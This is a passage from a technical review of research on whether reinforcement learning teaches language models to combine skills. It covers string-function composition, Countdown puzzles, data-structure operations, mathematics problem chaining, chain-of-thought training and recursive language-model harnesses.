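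The pass@k results depended on difficulty. On problems with one or two functions, the gap between the base model and the model trained with RL on compositions shrank as k grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. On harder problems the gap widened, and with five functions it grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues argue that a benchmark of mixed difficulty can hide such gains, because the easy problems dominate the average. By the arithmetic above, the gap would presumably shrink again at some much larger k, but making a million attempts at one problem is rarely practical.

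RL on single functions barely helped with compositions, which may explain an earlier negative result. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) used RL to train models on separate mathematical skills. The models often reached over 69% accuracy on each skill, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that required two of the skills together. Yuan and colleagues note that this training contained no composed problems, so nothing rewarded the models for composing.

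### Transfer to a different task

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether training a model to compose string functions would help it with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 99 from 95, 14 and 18 by adding 95 and 18 and then subtracting 14.

A model that had learned the basic skills of both string functions and Countdown solved about 17% of Countdown puzzles with three numbers. RL on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and RL that included two-function problems raised it to 35%. With four numbers, the model whose RL included two-function problems solved about 6% and the others almost none. None of these models had received RL on Countdown. A model that had learned to compose string functions but had not learned the basic skills of Countdown failed completely.

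They describe what transferred as a "meta-skill" of composition, much as Zhao and colleagues did after training small models on Skill-Mix. But Countdown mostly involves trying out combinations, which has little in common with working through nested functions. The model may instead have learned more general habits, such as continuing until it has dealt with every part of the question. Those habits would also be useful, but they wouldn't support the explanation that the model learned to compose.

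RL on Countdown also produces some generalization. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), models trained with RL on puzzles with three or four numbers improved on longer ones. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved nearly 70% of five-number puzzles and around 40% of six-number puzzles within 32 attempts. The models also solved puzzles whose patterns of operations the researchers had held out of training. Success depended heavily on the structure of the solution, and the paper suggests the main obstacle is having to look ahead.

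### Combining remembered facts with facts in the prompt

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, studied a combination closer to everyday use, in which a model must use remembered facts together with facts it has just read. They invented biographies with 39 kinds of relation, such as spouse, business partner and occupation. One skill was answering questions from memorized biographies, the other was answering them from biographies in the prompt, and combined questions needed both. For example, to give the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor, the model might have to read in the prompt that the editor is Amina Khan and remember who her business partner is.

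The questions required two to five facts, and the model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, wrote out its steps. Cheng and colleagues tested it on three kinds of combined question. The first used sequences of relations, or *paths*, that had appeared in the combined training questions, but with different people. The second used new paths made of familiar relations, which are held-out combinations in the sense used so far. The third used at least one relation that had not appeared in any training question, although the model had the facts it needed.

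| Training | Familiar paths | New paths, familiar relations | Paths with a new relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on combined questions | 90% | 76% | 18% |
| SFT on both single skills | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| SFT, then RL, on both single skills | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| SFT on both single skills, then RL on combined questions | 73% | 61% | 51% |
| SFT on single-skill and combined questions together | 80% | 63% | 43% |

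After SFT on about 181,000 combined questions, the model could handle familiar paths but scored only 18% on paths with a new relation. (An appendix gives 8% for what seems to be the same test.) With SFT on the two single skills followed by RL on only 12,800 combined questions, it scored 51%. RL helped much less when SFT had taught only one of the skills. Cheng and colleagues conclude that RL can create new combinations of skills, provided the model has already learned each skill.

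The RL stage used combined questions, so the model did not learn to combine the skills through single-skill training alone. When both stages used only single skills, it scored 28% on every kind of combined question. RL on single functions had likewise barely improved Yuan and colleagues' model on compositions.

Teaching the single skills first also has a narrower advantage than the headline comparison suggests. Across three runs that ended with RL on combined questions, models that started with SFT on combined questions averaged 67% on new paths made of familiar relations, and those that started with single skills averaged 66%. The averages were also close on familiar paths (80% and 83%), and differed widely only on paths with a new relation (32% and 49%). In a repeat with Llama-3.2-1B, starting with combined questions was better on new paths of familiar relations (72% against 59%) and worse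 on paths with a new relation (17% against 37%).

RL was responsible for only part of the improvement. SFT on a mixture of single-skill and combined questions, without RL, reached 43% on paths with a new relation, compared with 51% with RL and 18% with SFT on combined questions alone. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from training on the single skills.

Cheng and colleagues' pass@k results favour the view that RL added something. After SFT on single skills, RL gave the model a lead that persisted even with 512 attempts, whereas after SFT on combined questions the lead disappeared by 32. But once a model had learned both single skills, training on as few as 50 combined questions improved it considerably, whether by RL or imitation. The model may already have been close to combining the skills, much as Lake and Baroni's networks needed only a few composed "jump" commands to start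 handling others.

### When RL did not teach composition

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion using arithmetic problems in which symbols stand for numbers. The problems use the numbers 0 to 10, and results above 10 wrap around to 0, so 10 + 10 gives 9. Each problem assigns the numbers new symbols. In one example, e10 stands for 7, and the model has to add 3, add 10 and multiply by 4. The running results are 10, 9 and 3, so the answer is the symbol for 3.

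Some problems give the starting number and ask for the result, while others give the result and ask for the starting number. A solution can work forward through the operations or backward from the end. Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,048 solved problems with two to five operations, then trained it with RL on problems with six to nine. The table shows accuracy on the longer problems.

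| Strategies in the solved examples | Asked for the result: before RL | After RL | Asked for the starting number: before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97% | 99% | 11% | 11% |
| Backward only | 12% | 12% | 39% | 96% |
| Both, chosen at random | 64% | 97% | 27% | 94% |

RL taught the model to choose the right strategy for each type of problem when the examples contained both strategies. When they contained only one, RL could make the model better at it but never produced the other. The scores of 11% and 12% are hardly better than guessing among 11 symbols.

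In a further experiment, Krishnamurthy and colleagues chained problems so that the answer to one part became a number in the next. They fine-tuned one model on data that included two-part chains and another on separate problems only. They then trained both models with RL on chains of three to five parts. The first model improved substantially, but the second did not improve, although it had learned to solve the separate problems. They conclude that RL can extend composition to longer chains but cannot teach it from scratch, and they acknowledge that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

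### Solutions beyond the base model's reach

In both of these studies, the model's pretraining text could have contained examples of composition. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) raise this objection to Yuan and colleagues' experiment in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, and avoid the problem by pretraining a small transformer from scratch on strings of letters and a fixed set of replacement rules.

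Suppose one rule lets the model shorten "ae" to "c" and another lets it shorten "bc" to "a". It can then turn "bae" into "bc", and then into "a". The model was pretrained on long sequences of such single replacements, made in both directions and with no goal. In the RL stage, it had to shorten a string to one particular letter and earned a reward if the steps had the right format and ended with that letter. It could write only 256 tokens, too few to write out each replacement separately on the hardest problems. To solve them, it had to merge replacements, for example by going straight from "bae" to "a".

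Pretraining therefore included each single replacement but not the merged ones. This model had to combine at least some steps inside the network, whereas Yuan and colleagues' model could write out each function's result.

The base model failed on all 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, the model solved problems from both groups within 16 attempts. RL first made it better at single replacements. Merged replacements began to increase after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single ones by about iteration 12,500. The model increasingly reused merged replacements it had found earlier, so it was not just finding a lucky shortcut each time.

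This is stronger evidence for a new ability than the string-function experiment, because the researchers generated all of the pretraining data. But the length limit was a large part of why the base model couldn't solve the problems. With a higher limit, it might have solved some of them one replacement at a time. The only ability RL demonstrably added was doing several familiar steps at once.

Imitation did worse here too. The researchers trained another copy of the model on its own successful attempts, and this copy improved faster at first but then levelled off, while producing many replacements that broke the rules. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute this to how the two methods use failures. Suppose that two of four attempts at a problem succeed, and an invalid replacement appears in one of the successes and both of the failures. Imitation discards the failures and copies both successes,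 including the invalid step. Their RL method makes the step less likely because it is more common in the failures than in the successes.

Something similar may have happened with the string functions. One of them removes repeated letters, so a model that ignores it still gets the right answer when the string has no repeated letters. Imitating such a solution would teach the model to ignore functions. Either way, both studies had the model imitate its own successes, so their results are weak evidence of how well it would learn from carefully written solutions.

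Abdulsalam and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B and circuits of logic gates. Fine-tuning taught the model to simplify one gate at a time, under invented names. RL included problems that the model could solve within the length limit only by merging steps. The fine-tuned model rarely solved such problems in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 57 of 160 within 16 attempts, and every step in those solutions was valid.

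RL required two kinds of merger, and the model applied them correctly in all 42 test circuits where they came up, with different variables each time. In seven of nine circuits, it also correctly applied a closely related merger that RL had never required. It failed in all 11 circuits involving a fourth kind, which rests on a different logical principle. The new ability therefore extended beyond what RL had rewarded, but only to a similar case.

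### What could reconcile the results

The studies agree that rewarding single skills does little to help models combine them. In work on data structures, He and colleagues also found an advantage for RL on composed tasks. The studies differ on what a model must be able to do before such training can help.

Kong and colleagues offer a useful way to think about this. Suppose a helpful step, such as passing one function's result to the next, occurs in a share p of a model's attempts, and that attempts with this step succeed more often than those without it by a margin Δ. They show that the push RL gives towards the step is proportional to

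p(1 − p)Δ

RL can strengthen the step only if the model sometimes takes it (p > 0) and taking it raises the chance of a reward (Δ > 0).

Yuan and colleagues began RL with two-function problems, some of which their model could already solve. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. With that many attempts, a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt will have at least one success to learn from on 81% of problems, while a model with a 0.1% chance will have one on fewer than 2%. Krishnamurthy and colleagues went straight from separate problems to chains of at least three parts, so their second model may have had almost no genuine successes. They did not try RL on two-part chains first, which would be the closest equivalent to Yuan and colleagues' training.

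Their rewards may also have been less informative. With 11 possible answers and eight attempts per problem, random guessing would earn at least one reward on about half the problems. A model that cannot yet solve a chain would mostly be rewarded for lucky guesses. In Yuan and colleagues' task, by contrast, guessing almost never produces the right string.

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports the idea that the starting difficulty matters. It tested RL on compositions of four string functions from a set of 21. When RL started directly on these problems, accuracy stayed below 3%. When the model was first trained with SFT on composed examples, accuracy reached about 40%, and RL then raised it to about 50%, with half as much training in total. Four-function problems were evidently too hard for RL to start with, as chains of three to five parts may have been for Krishnamurthy and colleagues.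 The SFT result also shows that imitation can teach composition if the examples are good enough.

Yuan and colleagues also started from a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, which is several times larger than the Qwen model in the arithmetic experiments and probably had more practice with nested functions. Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned their model on solved examples for up to 20 passes, then penalized it during RL for moving away from its fine-tuned behaviour. Yuan and colleagues used two passes and no such penalty. Any of these differences could have made it harder for the smaller model to depart from the solutions it had copied.

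In Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment, pretraining strongly affected what the model learned later, even though it contained none of the final solutions. Merged replacements emerged sooner and more often when pretraining had included long runs of shortening steps. When the researchers broke up the runs but kept the number of shortening steps the same, the model produced far fewer merged replacements. Seeing steps in sequence seems to have prepared the model to combine them, which fits Krishnamurthy and colleagues' finding that a few two-part chains made the difference.

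Part of the dispute also depends on what counts as an ability. Suppose a solution needs five correct decisions, and a base model makes each one correctly 10% of the time. The whole solution has a probability of 1 in 100,000, so 1,024 attempts would find it about 1% of the time. If RL raises the probability of each correct decision to 90%, the model solves the problem on its first attempt 59% of the time. The base model could already make each decision correctly, as Yue and colleagues would expect, but the complete solution is new for any practical purpose.

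## Training on parts or on whole tasks in data structures and mathematics

In the string-function experiments, rewarding a model for applying single functions barely helped it apply two in a row. Developers would like to know how general this result is, because single skills are usually easier to teach and check than whole tasks. The most direct test comes from He and colleagues, who used RL to train copies of a language model on data-structure tasks, some on single operations and others on sequences of operations, and tested each copy on both.

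A data structure is a way of arranging information in a computer, such as a list or a tree. A program can compute the correct result of any operation on one, so the researchers could generate as many problems as they needed and check every answer automatically.

### Three ways to combine operations

He and colleagues represent each task as a graph. Each point is one use of a skill, and an arrow from one point to another means the later step needs the earlier one's result. They compare three structures.

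In the simplest tasks, the model repeats one skill, so the only new difficulty is the number of steps. For example, it might start with the list [1, 2, 3] and insert 4 at position 2 and then 5 at position 1, counting positions from 0. This gives [1, 2, 4, 3] and then [1, 5, 2, 4, 3].

A mixed chain uses different skills. With the same starting list, the model might insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1. The list becomes [1, 2, 4, 3], then [2, 4, 3], then [2, 5, 4, 3]. The model has to switch between skills and apply each one to the result of a different skill.

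In the third structure, the work branches and later merges. Suppose the model must find the run of neighbouring numbers with the largest sum in 2, −1, 3, −4. It splits the list in half and finds that the best run is 2 alone on the left and 3 alone on the right. But the best run overall is 2, −1, 3, which crosses the middle and adds up to 4. To find it, the model must also work out the largest sum of a run that touches the middle from each side (1 on the left and 3 on the right) and add the two. It therefore has to finish one half, keep the results while it works on the other, and then retrieve both. The actual task, building a "segment tree", repeats this at every level of splitting.

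### Single operations or sequences

The main model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct. For the two kinds of chain, He and colleagues used five data structures, ranging from plain lists to search trees. Training problems had lengths of 5 to 10 and test problems went up to 30, where length is the starting size of the structure and, for sequences, also the number of operations. Testing single operations on large structures therefore shows how much of the difficulty comes from size alone. The models could write out their reasoning but were rewarded only for a correct final answer.

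When the task repeated one skill, training on sequences of operations made the model better at both sequences and single operations, while training on single operations improved sequences only slightly. Accuracy fell much faster with length on sequences than on single operations, so the size of the structure was not the main problem.

When chains mixed insertions and deletions, training on single operations led to little or no improvement on sequences. Training on sequences clearly improved performance on sequences, and it improved performance on single operations about as much as training on those operations directly. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern.

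The difference was greatest on the branching task. Every version of the model was almost perfect at the single operations, but the accuracy of the version trained on single operations soon fell to nearly zero as the trees grew. The version trained on whole trees did far better, although its accuracy also dropped sharply on larger trees.

Part of the advantage of training on sequences may come from their being hard enough to learn from, especially on the branching task. Both kinds of training had the same number of steps, but a model learns very little from easy problems, because the RL method compares five attempts at each problem and the model learns almost nothing when all five succeed. If a model gets 98% of single operations right, all five attempts will succeed on about 90% of single-operation problems. On sequences of ten such operations, with independent errors, all five will succeed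 on only about 36%.

He and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions that a program had generated from templates. The fine-tuned model did well on problems of the training lengths but much worse on longer ones, where RL held up better. This is a fairer test of imitation than training a model on its own successful attempts, as the string-function study did.

Training on sequences brought only modest gains when the test required a new skill, such as splitting points along a second dimension, or presented a familiar problem as a story about clinic appointments. Training directly on the tasks with the extra dimension helped much more.

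### Tool calls and robots

In a pilot study, He and colleagues looked for the same asymmetry in tool use. They took requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model can turn a request into correct function calls. One group of models trained on 300 requests that needed a single call, and the other on 300 that needed several, such as looking up the weather in several cities. Again, training on single calls transferred poorly to requests that needed several, while training on several calls worked well for both kinds of request.

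This is weaker evidence about composition than the data-structure results. The model writes all the calls in one answer, so it never has to use the result of one call in the next. A model rewarded only for single calls may simply have learned to stop after one call.

Models that control robots also do much worse on combined tasks than on single skills. *ATOM-Bench* (2026) tested such models on real robot arms, using single skills and held-out combinations of them. Pi0.5 scored 83.3% on single skills with one type of robot and 79.5% with another, but completed only 15.8% and 16.7% of the combined tasks, respectively. It often completed some of the steps without finishing the task.

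### Accumulated error

He and colleagues propose two causes for the asymmetry. One is that small errors accumulate. If errors are independent and the model cannot recover from them, the product law from the image experiments gives its chance of completing T steps as p^T, where p is its accuracy per step:

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 55% | 13% |
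| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

A model that looks almost perfect on single operations can thus fail nearly half of all 30-step sequences. But a model that does well on whole sequences must also do well on single operations that resemble their first steps, provided that a mistake in the first step ruins the final answer. If it solves 90% of sequences, it can get at most 10% of first steps wrong, however long the sequences are.

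Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) made the case about accumulated error earlier, in *Faith and Fate*. They tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and dynamic programming, a method that builds a solution from the solutions of smaller problems. They also derived how errors accumulate as a task needs more steps in sequence or in parallel.

The table can also be read more optimistically. In Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, the same formula gives the number of steps that a model can complete half the time, which is ln(0.5)/ln(p). At 98% accuracy per step this is about 34 steps, at 99% it is 69, and at 99.9% it is 693. Near the top of the scale, an improvement that hardly shows on a short test can make a model capable of tasks ten times as long. (A program that breaks a long task into short calls is another way to reduce accumulated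 error.)

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. The prompt assigns numbers to common words, and the model has to keep a running total as it receives more words. When models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, even Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from almost perfect on the first step to below 50% within 15 turns.

Accuracy on individual steps also declined as the task went on. When the researchers put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, models made more new mistakes. Larger models showed the same effect, but the Qwen3 models trained to reason at length before answering did not. The effect matters most on tasks where a model can recover from a mistake, because on other tasks the first error already causes failure.

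### Unfamiliar intermediate states

The other cause is that a sequence of operations produces states that were rare in training on single operations. For example, a deletion in training might start from a freshly generated list, while one later in a sequence starts from a list that several insertions and deletions have already changed.

He and colleagues combine the two causes in one inequality:

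P(failure) ≤ C · ε

Here ε is the error rate on single operations in training. A situation is an operation together with the state it applies to. Each situation the model could face has a ratio, which is the number of times it is expected to occur in a correct sequence divided by its share of the single-operation training data. C is the largest of these ratios. If training matches the sequences perfectly, C equals the number of steps, so a 2% error rate guarantees only that the failure rate over 30 steps is at most 60%. If the sequences often visit states that were rare in training, C is larger and the guarantee soon becomes useless.

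An extreme example from the proof shows why the location of errors matters. A model has to insert the numbers 1 to 30 into a list in order. It handles the first 29 insertions perfectly and always fails on the last, so it never completes the list, even though its error rate on single insertions is only 3.3%. If errors were spread randomly at that same rate, it would complete the list 36% of the time.

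When two branches of a task are both ready, the model has to choose which to work on. Practice on single operations can't teach it to choose, because a single operation never presents that choice. Even a model with perfect accuracy on single operations may therefore fail at the whole task.

If accumulated error were the only problem, success would fall smoothly as sequences got longer, and training on single operations should help a great deal. Raising accuracy per step from 98% to 99% would raise success on 30-step sequences from 55% to 74%. If unfamiliar states are the problem, failures should cluster where the model switches from one skill to another or where branches merge, and improving accuracy on ordinary single operations might not help.

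The results for chains suggest that unfamiliar states are part of the problem, because models improved at single operations without improving much at sequences. He and colleagues also found that the model trained on single operations performed much like the untrained one, however often a sequence switched between insertion and deletion. But randomly generated sequences with more switches also tend to be longer, so that finding doesn't cleanly separate the causes. A better test would be to train on single operations that start from states in the middle of sequences. If unfamiliar states are the main problem, that training should transfer much better to sequences.

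### What newer models have overtaken

Some of the limits described above were found in older or smaller models. Sinha and colleagues measured how many steps of their running-total task a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six steps. With written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it would make about one in every 10,000 steps. Stronger models have since replaced all of these models.

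So the failures that Dziri and colleagues found in GPT-4 don't show a fixed limit on transformers. Errors still accumulate over the steps of a task, but the error per step has become so small that it matters only for much longer tasks. However, adding numbers is an easier test than a chain of mixed operations, because a model can group additions in any order but has to perform mixed operations one after another.

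### Two mathematical skills at once

*OMEGA* tested less mechanical combinations and found that RL on separate mathematical skills rarely helped models combine them. For each pair of skills, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on 500 problems of each kind. One pair was finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and finding the roots of a polynomial. The test asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, and RL did not improve the model's results on it.

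Results were better for two pairs. One combined rotating the diagonals of a polygon with counting patterns in random words. Accuracy on the test, which was to count the rectangles that the sides and diagonals of a regular polygon can form, rose from 5% to 20%. The other combined finding the rank of a matrix (its number of independent rows) with calculating the probability that no letter stays in place when a word is shuffled. Accuracy there rose from 30% to 38%.

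The choice of skills seemed to matter. When the researchers replaced one skill in the polygon pair with another from the same area of mathematics, accuracy reached only 7% or 10%, and when they replaced both, it fell to 2%. But each test had only 20 to 50 problems, so even the rise from 5% to 20% could mean just three more correct answers.

The failures are also doubtful evidence that models cannot combine skills. *OMEGA* deliberately avoids problems that a model could solve by applying one skill and then the other, and many of its test problems need an extra idea. The published example of the polynomial test uses x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. Their common divisor, x² + 1, has no real roots, so a model that had learned to find real roots would learn nothing about the divisor by finding them. The sequences used by He and colleagues need no such extra idea, so failures on them are better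 evidence about composition.

A later study by some of the same researchers found a case where training on parts worked well. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used RL to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside a polygon. They trained it on six variations separately, including a rotating container, a moving container and gravity. The model then solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two variations, such as a moving container with gravity, up from almost none before RL.

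Sun and colleagues attribute the contrast with *OMEGA* to how the parts fit together. A programmer can merge the code for a moving container with the code for gravity, whereas combining two mathematical skills may require a new strategy. Another difference is that each "single" skill in the simulation task required a complete working program, so the model had already practised most of the whole task and needed to add only one feature. The computer also ran the program, so the model did not have to track the ball through every collision.

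### The shape of a solution

Tasks with the same number of steps can differ in difficulty. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* shows this with the Countdown number puzzle. Any solution with four numbers needs three operations, but those operations can be combined in different ways.

In (5 + 3) × (7 − 4), the last operation performed joins two equally complex parts, so the expression is balanced. In (8 × 5 − 4) ÷ 3, the more complicated part comes first, which makes the expression left-heavy. In 6 ÷ (1 − 3 ÷ 4), the more complicated part comes second, which makes the expression right-heavy. To write this last expression from left to right, a model has to write "6 ÷" before it has written the part that makes the division useful.

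The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on puzzles with three and four numbers. Ordinary Countdown generators produce mostly additions and subtractions, so the researchers built their puzzles to cover all patterns about equally. The models learned balanced expressions first and had the most difficulty with right-heavy ones. The table shows how often the models' final answers of each shape were correct for subtraction and division, where the order of the two sides matters.

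| Last operation | Shape | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | Balanced | 92% | 89% | 90% |
| Subtraction | Left-heavy | 81% | 78% | 84% |
| Subtraction | Right-heavy | 73% | 76% | 86% |
| Division | Balanced | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Division | Left-heavy | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| Division | Right-heavy | 61% | 76% | 80% |

A calculation based only on the number of steps would give all three shapes the same score. However, the extra difficulty of right-heavy expressions was much smaller in the 7B model, and it disappeared for subtraction. Looking ahead may therefore be mainly a problem for small models.

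To test held-out combinations, the researchers removed the pattern A ÷ B + C from training, along with every four-number pattern built from it. Before RL, the model could already write such expressions but rarely used them on the right puzzles. During RL on the other patterns, it began to solve puzzles with the missing three-number pattern, and later with the four-number ones. He and colleagues trained on single operations, whereas these training puzzles all required combining operations, so the model had plenty of practice at it.

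There is some evidence of the same preference in mathematical proofs. The researchers examined Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, which writes proofs for the proof checker Lean, and looked at steps that split a proof into two parts. Right-heavy proofs made up 35% of its fine-tuning examples, but 29% of the proofs it wrote for the same problems after RL. The share of balanced proofs rose from 51% to 56%. The pre-RL version of the model was not available, so part of this change may have come from fine-tuning.

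### From two-part problems to three-part ones

If whole tasks teach more than parts, developers can make new training problems by joining old ones. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this with 12,000 mathematics problems, after noticing that easy problems soon stop being useful in RL. After 50 training steps, Qwen3-4B-Base got every attempt right on more than half of the problems, and that share later levelled off at around 75%.

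To join two problems, the researchers assign a variable to the answer to the first, replace a number in the second with another variable, and state how the two variables are related. In their example, the first answer is 7, which they call X. They replace a 1 in the second problem with Y and add that Y is 6 less than X. The model has to solve the first problem to find Y, but it earns a reward only for the final answer.

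Xu and colleagues then tested the models on chains of three problems, which neither kind of training had included:

| Model | After RL on single problems | After RL on two-part problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 40% | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46% | 74% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 58% | 78% |

These models had practised passing one answer into the next problem, so the result is closer to length generalization than to combining skills for the first time. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the unusual wording, which models trained on single problems had never seen. But this familiarity cannot explain why the models also improved on ordinary tests. After training on 12,000 two-part problems, the 4B model's average over six tests of mathematics and general knowledge rose to 30.3%, compared with 28.1% after training on the original problems.

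The link between the problems was essential. When Xu and colleagues put two independent problems in the same prompt, the average fell to 24.8%. When they linked the problems but supplied the intermediate answer, the average was 28.0%, no better than after training on the original problems. Training on three-part problems from the start gave 29.8%, slightly less than training on two-part ones. The best result, 36.4%, came from training on single problems, then pairs, then chains of three.

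In one of their preliminary tests, training on single problems did carry over to pairs. Further RL on ordinary problems raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 2.3 percentage points on single problems and by 6.6 on pairs. If both halves of a pair were equally hard and errors were independent, the improvement on single problems would account for at most about 4.6 points of the 6.6-point gain. Each single problem here already takes several steps of reasoning, so training on them also gave the model practice at composition.

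## Combining skills through written steps and programs

The models that Xu and colleagues trained could write down their answer to the first problem before using it in the second. Earlier experiments suggest why this helps so much. The small transformers that had learned Mara's teacher was Otto often failed to name her teacher's home town, because their upper layers had never learned to look it up. If a model writes "Otto", the word enters the network at the first layer, like any word in a prompt, and every layer is available for the next step. Finding Otto's home town is then almost the same as recalling a single fact, which the model has been trained to do.

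### Training on written steps

Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, tested this with nearly the same design as Wang and colleagues, in which some facts appear in training but are never combined with others. For example, suppose a model learns that Lima is the capital of Peru and that the Andes are a natural feature of Peru, but no two-hop training question uses either fact. The model must then name a natural feature of the country whose capital is Lima.

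As Wang and colleagues had found, the model never learned to answer such questions when it was trained to give only the final answer. When the training answers also included the bridge entity, it answered new questions about practised facts almost perfectly within about 4,000 training steps, and it learned to answer the held-out questions too. A version with only two layers got 99.4% of the held-out questions right.

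The pairs of facts in these questions are new, and Yao and colleagues say that the combinations of relation types are new too. If they divided the facts at random, this second claim can't be true of most questions, because 200 relations form only 40,000 ordered pairs and the roughly 270,000 training questions would have covered nearly all of them.

Yao and colleagues also traced how the trained network reached its answers. Once it had written the bridge entity, it treated the second step as a single-fact question, working out the final answer from that entity and the second relation without using the start of the question.

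The written steps have to be right, at least in this setting. When 5% of the two-hop training examples had a wrong final answer, the two-layer model still got 97.8% of held-out questions right. When 5% had a wrong bridge entity instead, it got 51.3% right. With 20% of examples corrupted, it got 77.6% right when the final answers were wrong and 7.5% when the bridge entities were. But corrupting the mathematical expressions in worked solutions hardly affected what Qwen2.5-3B, a pretrained model, learned from them about school mathematics problems, perhaps because it could already do the arithmetic.

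A small model that had learned to write two steps failed on three-hop questions, but it succeeded when Yao and colleagues split each question into two overlapping two-hop questions and asked them separately. Qwen3-4B did generalize to longer chains in experiments by Liang and colleagues, but it had probably seen a lot of written reasoning in pretraining.

Models may not always need written steps to combine what they have learned. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports that changing only the training data had some success in getting small transformers to answer held-out two-hop questions directly. Its main experiments use just 200 entities.

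### What a long chain leaves in view

A model that writes out its steps still has access to all its earlier work, including parts irrelevant to the current step. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether those irrelevant parts do any harm. They trained six-layer transformers to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring that gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7.

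Two models learned from the same worked solutions. One wrote all its work as a single text, while the other started each sub-problem in an empty context and passed back only the answer. Both were almost perfect on new problems of the lengths used in training. The table gives their results on longer problems.

| Length of the full solution, relative to the training limit | One long text | Separate contexts |
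|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.25 times | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 2 to 2.5 times | 10.6% | 98.6% |
| 3 to 5 times | 10.1% | 92.4% |
| Over 5 times | 9.7% | 76.4% |

The first model did about as well as guessing a digit. It could in principle have learned the right rule, since Yang and colleagues prove that a slightly deeper transformer can pick out the current sub-problem from the full text. But training favours simple rules that fit the data, and the simplest one may be a shortcut. For example, if the result of an inner step often equals the final answer in short problems, the model may learn to copy it. The second model can't learn this shortcut because that result isn't in its input.

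Separate contexts help only if the sub-problems are similar to those in training. The second model's accuracy fell on the longest problems because some of their sub-problems were longer than any in training.

### How a recursive language model works

Yang and colleagues' models learned from worked solutions how to divide a problem. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies a system in which a language model has to find the division itself. In this *recursive language model*, or RLM, the harness stores a long input in a Python session and gives the main model only the question and a short description of the input. The main model writes code to inspect the input, cut it up and send short pieces to fresh calls of a language model. Each fresh call sees only what the code sends it. The results go back into the Python session, and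 the main model sees only what its code prints.

One example comes from OOLONG, a benchmark of questions about long lists. The input is a list of 6,374 general-knowledge questions, about 618,000 characters long. Each answer belongs to one of six categories, such as "human being" or "entity", but the list doesn't label the questions by category. The task is to say whether "human being" is more or less common than "entity".

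The main model first prints 500 characters to see the format. It then writes code that separates the questions, groups them into batches of 20 and sends each batch to a fresh call, which labels each question with a category. The code counts the labels, and the model compares the two totals and submits the correct answer, "more common than". The run took seven turns and 321 fresh calls. In training, the model had solved a similar task with 787 questions by writing the same program, which made 41 calls. A few wrong labels usually won't change which category is more common, so errors do less harm here than in a chain where each step depends on the last.

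Zhang and colleagues call a run like this *locally in-distribution*, meaning that the whole task is unlike those in training but each call to the model receives an input of a kind it can handle. They use the term loosely, counting a call as familiar if the model can do it reliably, whether or not training included anything similar. This could make the idea circular, because any system will probably succeed if all its calls do, so they looked for evidence besides the final score. On most long tasks, what the main model wrote overlapped heavily with a successful training run, and the fresh calls labelled OOLONG questions about as accurately in the test as in training.

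Both conditions matter. Pi, a harness for coding agents, solved a short OOLONG task in training. It then did almost the same thing on the long version (a similarity of 0.92, where 1 is identical) but gave the wrong answer. The two RLM runs described above had a similarity of only 0.60, and both gave the right answer. Zhang and colleagues found that Pi often learned strategies that worked only on short inputs, such as reading a fixed part of the data.

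They also express the two conditions as a lower bound on the test score J:

J ≥ R − e − R·h − s

R is the highest possible score, and e is how far the system falls short of it on the training tasks. The term h measures how much the main model's choice of program changes between training and test, and s measures how much worse those programs work on the test tasks. If R is 1, e is 0.05, h is 0.1 and s is 0.2, the system will score at least 0.65. The bound shows that a good plan is not enough if the fresh calls can't carry it out, but it doesn't predict when h and s will be small.

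### Training on short tasks and testing on long ones

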